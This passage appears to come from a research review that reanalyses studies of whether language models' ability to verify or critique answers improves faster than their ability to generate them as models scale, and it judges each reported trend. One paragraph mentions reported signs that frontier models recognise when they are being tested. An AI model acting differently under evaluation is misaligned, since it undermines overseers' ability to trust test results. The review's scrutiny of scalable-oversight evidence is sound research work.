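The trend on the synthetic tasks is undecided. The researchers described it as less clear, and the training data are a more serious problem there. Each model learned to judge and criticise a set of answers, half of them wrong, from a model of its own size. A model that adds correctly 99% of the time would need to attempt about five million sums to produce 50,000 wrong answers. The researchers sometimes repeated examples when accuracy was very high or very low, so the largest and smallest models may have had less varied training data than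 those in the middle.

### A flat CD gap can hide a change

On summaries, the CD gap was positive and roughly constant across the five models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. That conclusion requires a positive gap in the largest model, but no particular trend across models. It also depends on how much of the gap comes from knowledge of flaws rather than from writing style or labelers' habits.

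The flat trend is harder to interpret because the generators improved. If each summary is either flawless or flawed, and a share *p* are flawless, the gap is *p*(1 − *p*) times the discriminator's advantage in skill, *J*_D − *J*_C. The next table applies this formula to the approximate shares of flawless summaries that labelers reported.

| Illustration: a constant CD gap of 0.03 | Smallest model | Largest model |
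|---|---|---|
| Share of flawless summaries, *p* | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.128 | 0.210 |
| Implied difference in skill, *J*_D − *J*_C | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The implied difference in skill falls by about 39%, whatever the size of the constant gap, which suggests that the critics were catching up. The calculation is less suited to ratings on a seven-point scale, and it assumes that labelers missed flaws equally often at every model size. If they missed more of the large models' flaws, *p* rose by less than it appears, and the difference in skill also shrank by less.

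Other evidence from the same study suggests that the CD gap might widen with scale when there are more answers to choose from. The main results used the better of two answers. When Saunders and colleagues let the judge choose from more, the discriminator's gains seemed to grow slightly with model size, but the critic's did not. These results were noisy, and the test set was too small to detect modest changes reliably, even in the main comparison. The trend on summaries is therefore undecided, and calling the gap "constant" overstates the evidence.

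On the synthetic tasks, whether a rise or fall in the gap narrows or widens it depends on the gap's sign. Saunders and colleagues reported that the gap may fall with scale on most of these tasks and rise on RACE, the multiple-choice reading task.

- On 3-SAT the gap was positive, so a fall would mean that the critic was catching up with the discriminator.
- On addition and alphabetical ordering it was negative, so a fall would mean that the critic was extending its lead.
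- On RACE it was also negative, so a rise would mean that the critic's lead was shrinking.

The critic's lead on RACE could shrink because the discriminator improved or because fewer pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. It is unlikely to shrink because the critic got worse, since critiques were already near their ceiling. These trends also remain unsettled because the validity check helps critics and the training data differ.

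### The relative gap and training compute

Song and colleagues reported that the relative gap rises steadily with pre-training compute under some ways of asking for a verdict, and conjectured that it is linear in the logarithm of compute. They saw no similar trend in the absolute gap. Their full results on grade-school maths cover 21 base models in six families, which allows 15 comparisons between adjacent sizes within a family.

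| Method | Relative gap rose | Absolute gap rose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned verdict | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reasoned score of at least 8 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Multiple choice, best 20% per question | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Tournament, five rounds | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The absolute and relative gaps differ less in how they change with model scale than the paper suggests. With reasoned verdicts, which the paper omits from its plot of the absolute gap, the absolute gap rose almost as regularly as the relative one. The relative gap with reasoned scores is also not quite monotonic, since it fell from 6.92% for Qwen-1.5 4B to 5.50% for the 7B model.

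The relative gap divides by the room left for improvement, so it tends to rise with accuracy even when judging does not improve. For Qwen-1.5, this effect accounts for most of the rise in the relative gap from 4B to 72B. With reasoned scores, the absolute gap went from 2.14 to 2.47 percentage points while accuracy went from 50% to 75%. Had the absolute gap stayed at 2.14 points, its ratio to the remaining room would still have nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 8.4%. Song and colleagues reported a relative gap that slightly more than doubled.

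Dividing the gap cannot explain the difference between the smallest models and the rest, because a gap of zero stays zero whatever it is divided by. The next table compares the smallest and largest model of each family. The last column gives the factor by which filtering multiplied the overall odds of a correct answer, which accounts for both the floor and the ceiling.

| Family, reasoned score of at least 8 | Accuracy (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap (%) | Odds factor |
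|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 0.5B to 72B | 11 to 75 | −0.01 to 2.47 | −0.1 to 15.0 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Qwen-2, 0.5B to 72B | 26 to 82 | 0.64 to 2.08 | 1.6 to 14.3 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 12 to 48 | 0.25 to 3.44 | 0.4 to 12.2 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Llama-3, 8B to 70B | 46 to 74 | 2.10 to 2.59 | 6.2 to 13.2 | 1.09 to 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 49 to 72 | 2.09 to 2.71 | 7.0 to 12.7 | 1.09 to 1.15 |
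| Yi-1.5, 6B to 34B | 56 to 74 | 1.88 to 2.86 | 6.6 to 16.7 | 1.08 to 1.17 |

All three measures rise with model scale in all six families. A floor effect also does not explain why Qwen-1.5 0.5B shows no gap, because the model would have gained about 1.4 points if its odds had been multiplied by the same factor as the 72B model's.

The direction of the trend therefore holds for base models on this test, but the results do not show that the trend is linear. From Qwen-1.5 4B to 32B, the odds factor stayed between 1.08 and 1.09 while the absolute gap fell slightly. The odds factor is also imperfect because it is calculated from overall accuracies, so it depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. A fixed threshold of 8 may also filter more strictly in some models than in others. Song and colleagues called their scaling analysis primarily observational and proposed a more extensive study.

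They also said that small models cannot improve their answers by checking them, and that three such models had zero or negative gaps under nearly every method. Their results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Llama-2 7B had no negative gap in any of the eight settings, and Qwen-2 0.5B had only one. Many of these gaps are well under one point, so it is safer to say that small models gain little.

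### Why strong models seem to gain little from judging themselves

Lu and colleagues appear to contradict this trend. They studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks, though their results on size come from the 21 post-trained models. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from judging their own answers. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, more from judging other models in their family, and most from judging other families.

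Part of the conflict arises because Lu and colleagues reported verifier gain, an absolute measure, but compared it with a trend in the relative gap. A constant verifier gain of 0.02 is 4% of the possible improvement at an accuracy of 50% and 20% at 90%, so both findings could hold for the same models. Some conflict remains, however, because Lu and colleagues asked for reasoning followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect, and under the most similar method in the earlier study, the absolute gap also rose with model size.

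Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used a temperature of 0.7 and the same cutoff for improbable words. But the earlier study limited outputs to 512 tokens and the later one to 8,192, which gives reasoning models much more space to correct an answer before it is judged. The tasks also differ, and an average over nine sets, some of which test knowledge, can stay flat while the gain on grade-school maths rises.

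Post-training is the best-supported explanation. Song and colleagues found their trend in base models, and it often did not hold in instruction-trained ones. In one such family, Qwen-1.5-Chat, even accuracy did not rise steadily with size. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, reasoning training also reduced the gain from self-judging. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones.

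How post-training has this effect is less clear. Self-checking during writing and higher accuracy may both contribute. Post-training might also shrink the gap in advance if it includes a step similar to training a model on its own filtered answers. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, in this way, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The smallest model's answers also became less varied, which leaves a judge less to choose from. Song and colleagues noted that Llama 3.1 had been through a similar step. Yet the Llama 3 family, which includes Llama 3.1 in the later study, still gained more from self-judging than Qwen3 did, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

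### Why strong models seem to gain more from judging other families

A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while those of other model families leave more, and this difference alone can produce the reported pattern. In the next example, each verifier has the same *t* and *f* whoever wrote the answer, so the pattern cannot come from favouritism or from errors that are harder to detect.

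| Illustration | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Accuracy of its own answers | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Average accuracy of other families | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Verifier gain on its own answers | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Verifier gain on other families' answers | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Lu and colleagues' averaging method may strengthen the pattern. A verifier's cross-family average excludes solvers from its own family, so Qwen3 solvers count towards a Llama 3 verifier's average but not a Qwen3 verifier's. The strongest verifiers are therefore tested on weaker solvers on average, whose answers leave more room for improvement and whose errors are probably easier to spot.

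The comparison before and after post-training has a similar flaw. Lu and colleagues counted base and post-trained models as separate families, so the outside solvers included the strong Qwen3 models for Qwen3-Base verifiers, but the weaker Qwen3-Base models for Qwen3 verifiers. The other five outside families were the same for both, so this difference is unlikely to explain all of the substantial improvement.

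Both of Lu and colleagues' findings survive in part. A developer who has a strong reasoning model filter its own answers should expect a small absolute gain, whatever the cause. Filtering other families' answers did produce a larger gain for the pairs tested, but this does not show that an outside verifier is better at equal difficulty. A researcher could test this by having each model judge its own answers and those of an equally accurate model from another family, on questions that both models sometimes get wrong.

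### Trends reported in 2026

*The Future of Facts* reports that distillation widens the gap between verifying and producing facts in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families. Replacing balanced accuracy with *J* removes the trend for Gemini and reverses it for GPT, so it is unclear whether the gap is wider in small models.

Some of the underlying changes do not depend on that choice. Smaller models rarely produced a correct answer that their larger counterparts missed. They also kept more of the ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change generation accuracy or overall verification accuracy at any size, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. *The Future of Facts* notes signs that frontier models recognise when they are being tested, which makes results for the most capable models harder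 to interpret.

Its experiments with invented facts suggest the opposite trend. After eight open models had learned the facts, the researchers trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models, so the remaining gap would be wider there. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the experiments used only two sizes from each of four model families and one set of invented facts. But it shows that the order in which a model learned things can matter as much as its size.

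*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reported that the gap between generating and judging grew with model size in short-story writing, where there are no right answers. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with single, unselected ones. Selection helped the larger model more at every number of stories tested, and it helped both models more as that number increased.

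Win rates start at 50% for both models and stories are seldom perfect, so this design avoids some problems of right-or-wrong tasks. But even if size had no effect, the larger of two models would do better half the time. The results at different numbers of stories come from the same two models, so they do not add independent evidence about size.

The ground truth also comes from a single model, GPT-5.2. The 8B model may choose better stories, or its choices may simply be closer to GPT-5.2's. A version of Qwen3-4B was trained on its own comparisons, and people preferred its stories 70.5% of the time, which suggests that the comparisons contain real information about quality. However, Motwani and colleagues reported this result for the 4B model, so it does not test whether the gap grows with size, which remains undecided.

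Neither of these 2026 studies measured critiques separately from verdicts, so they cannot be used to update the 2022 CD results, even though one tested much more capable models.

### Two findings from crossed designs

The most robust results come from studies that varied the verifier and the generator separately. They support the conclusions that better verifiers judge the same answers more accurately and that better generators make errors that are harder to detect.

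Evidence that larger models are better verifiers includes human ratings of critiques in the 2022 grid, filtering gains in Song and colleagues' grid, and balanced accuracy across 15 verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study. In a clean comparison by Lu and colleagues, models from one family all judged answers from the same outside solvers, and the larger models were consistently more accurate. These studies use different measures and labels, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all their results.

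It is safer to say that larger verifiers are more accurate than to say that they detect more errors. In Lu and colleagues' results, larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted followed no consistent pattern and often rose. When verifiers judged answers from other model families, that share fell only slightly as the verifier's solving ability increased. A larger verifier can therefore be more accurate overall but hardly better at catching mistakes, which matters most for oversight. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found that even balanced accuracy barely improved with solving ability.

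The main evidence that better generators' errors are harder to detect is that error detection rates fall as generators improve in all three subjects of Zhou and colleagues' grid. The critiques in the 2022 grid also support this.

Wrong answer keys are the main remaining threat, because they make up a larger share of a strong generator's recorded errors. Zhou and colleagues' procedure keeps questions with wrong keys, since every generator appears to fail them. To see how much this could explain, suppose that Qwen2.5-72B really detected 68% of errors whoever made them, and rejected 5% of correct answers. If *w* is the share of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors that are real, the measured rate of 0.17 requires

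0.68*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.17,

so *w* is about 0.19. Four in five of the recorded errors would have to be correct answers. The physics audit described earlier found an even higher share, so this is not impossible, but that audit covered a much stronger model on flawed benchmarks. It would also have to be true to a similar degree in three subjects. Wrong keys probably exaggerate the decline without producing all of it.

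Neither finding determines how self-judging changes with scale, because the two effects work against each other and their balance may differ between tasks and in later models.

| Reported trend | Main problem left open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critique of summaries improves (Saunders and colleagues) | Models trained only by imitation; the measure of scale may include critique ability | Survives for these models |
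| Self-critique improves on synthetic tasks (Saunders and colleagues) | Training data differed by model size | Undecided |
| CD gap is constant on summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | Better generators, missed flaws and small samples could hide a change | Undecided |
| CD gap falls on most synthetic tasks and rises on RACE (Saunders and colleagues) | Ceilings, help from the validity check, different training data | Undecided |
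| Relative gap rises with the logarithm of compute (Song and colleagues) | Dividing by the room left inflates the rise; base models only | Survives in part: the direction holds, the straight line does not |
| Absolute gap shows no similar trend (Song and colleagues) | With reasoned verdicts it rises in 13 of 15 steps | Undecided |
| Strong models gain little from judging themselves (Lu and colleagues) | Ceilings and post-training | Survives in part: the small gain is real, its cause is unclear |
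| Strong models gain more from judging other families (Lu and colleagues) | Other families' answers leave more room for improvement | Survives in part |
| Smaller models have wider factual gaps (*The Future of Facts*) | The trend disappears or reverses with *J* | Undecided |
| The gap in story writing grows with size (Motwani and colleagues) | Two models, with another model's preferences as ground truth | Undecided |
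| Better verifiers judge the same answers more accurately (several studies) | Small improvement on hard problems and in catching errors | Survives |
| Better generators' errors are harder to detect (Zhou and colleagues and others) | Wrong answer keys may exaggerate the decline | Survives |
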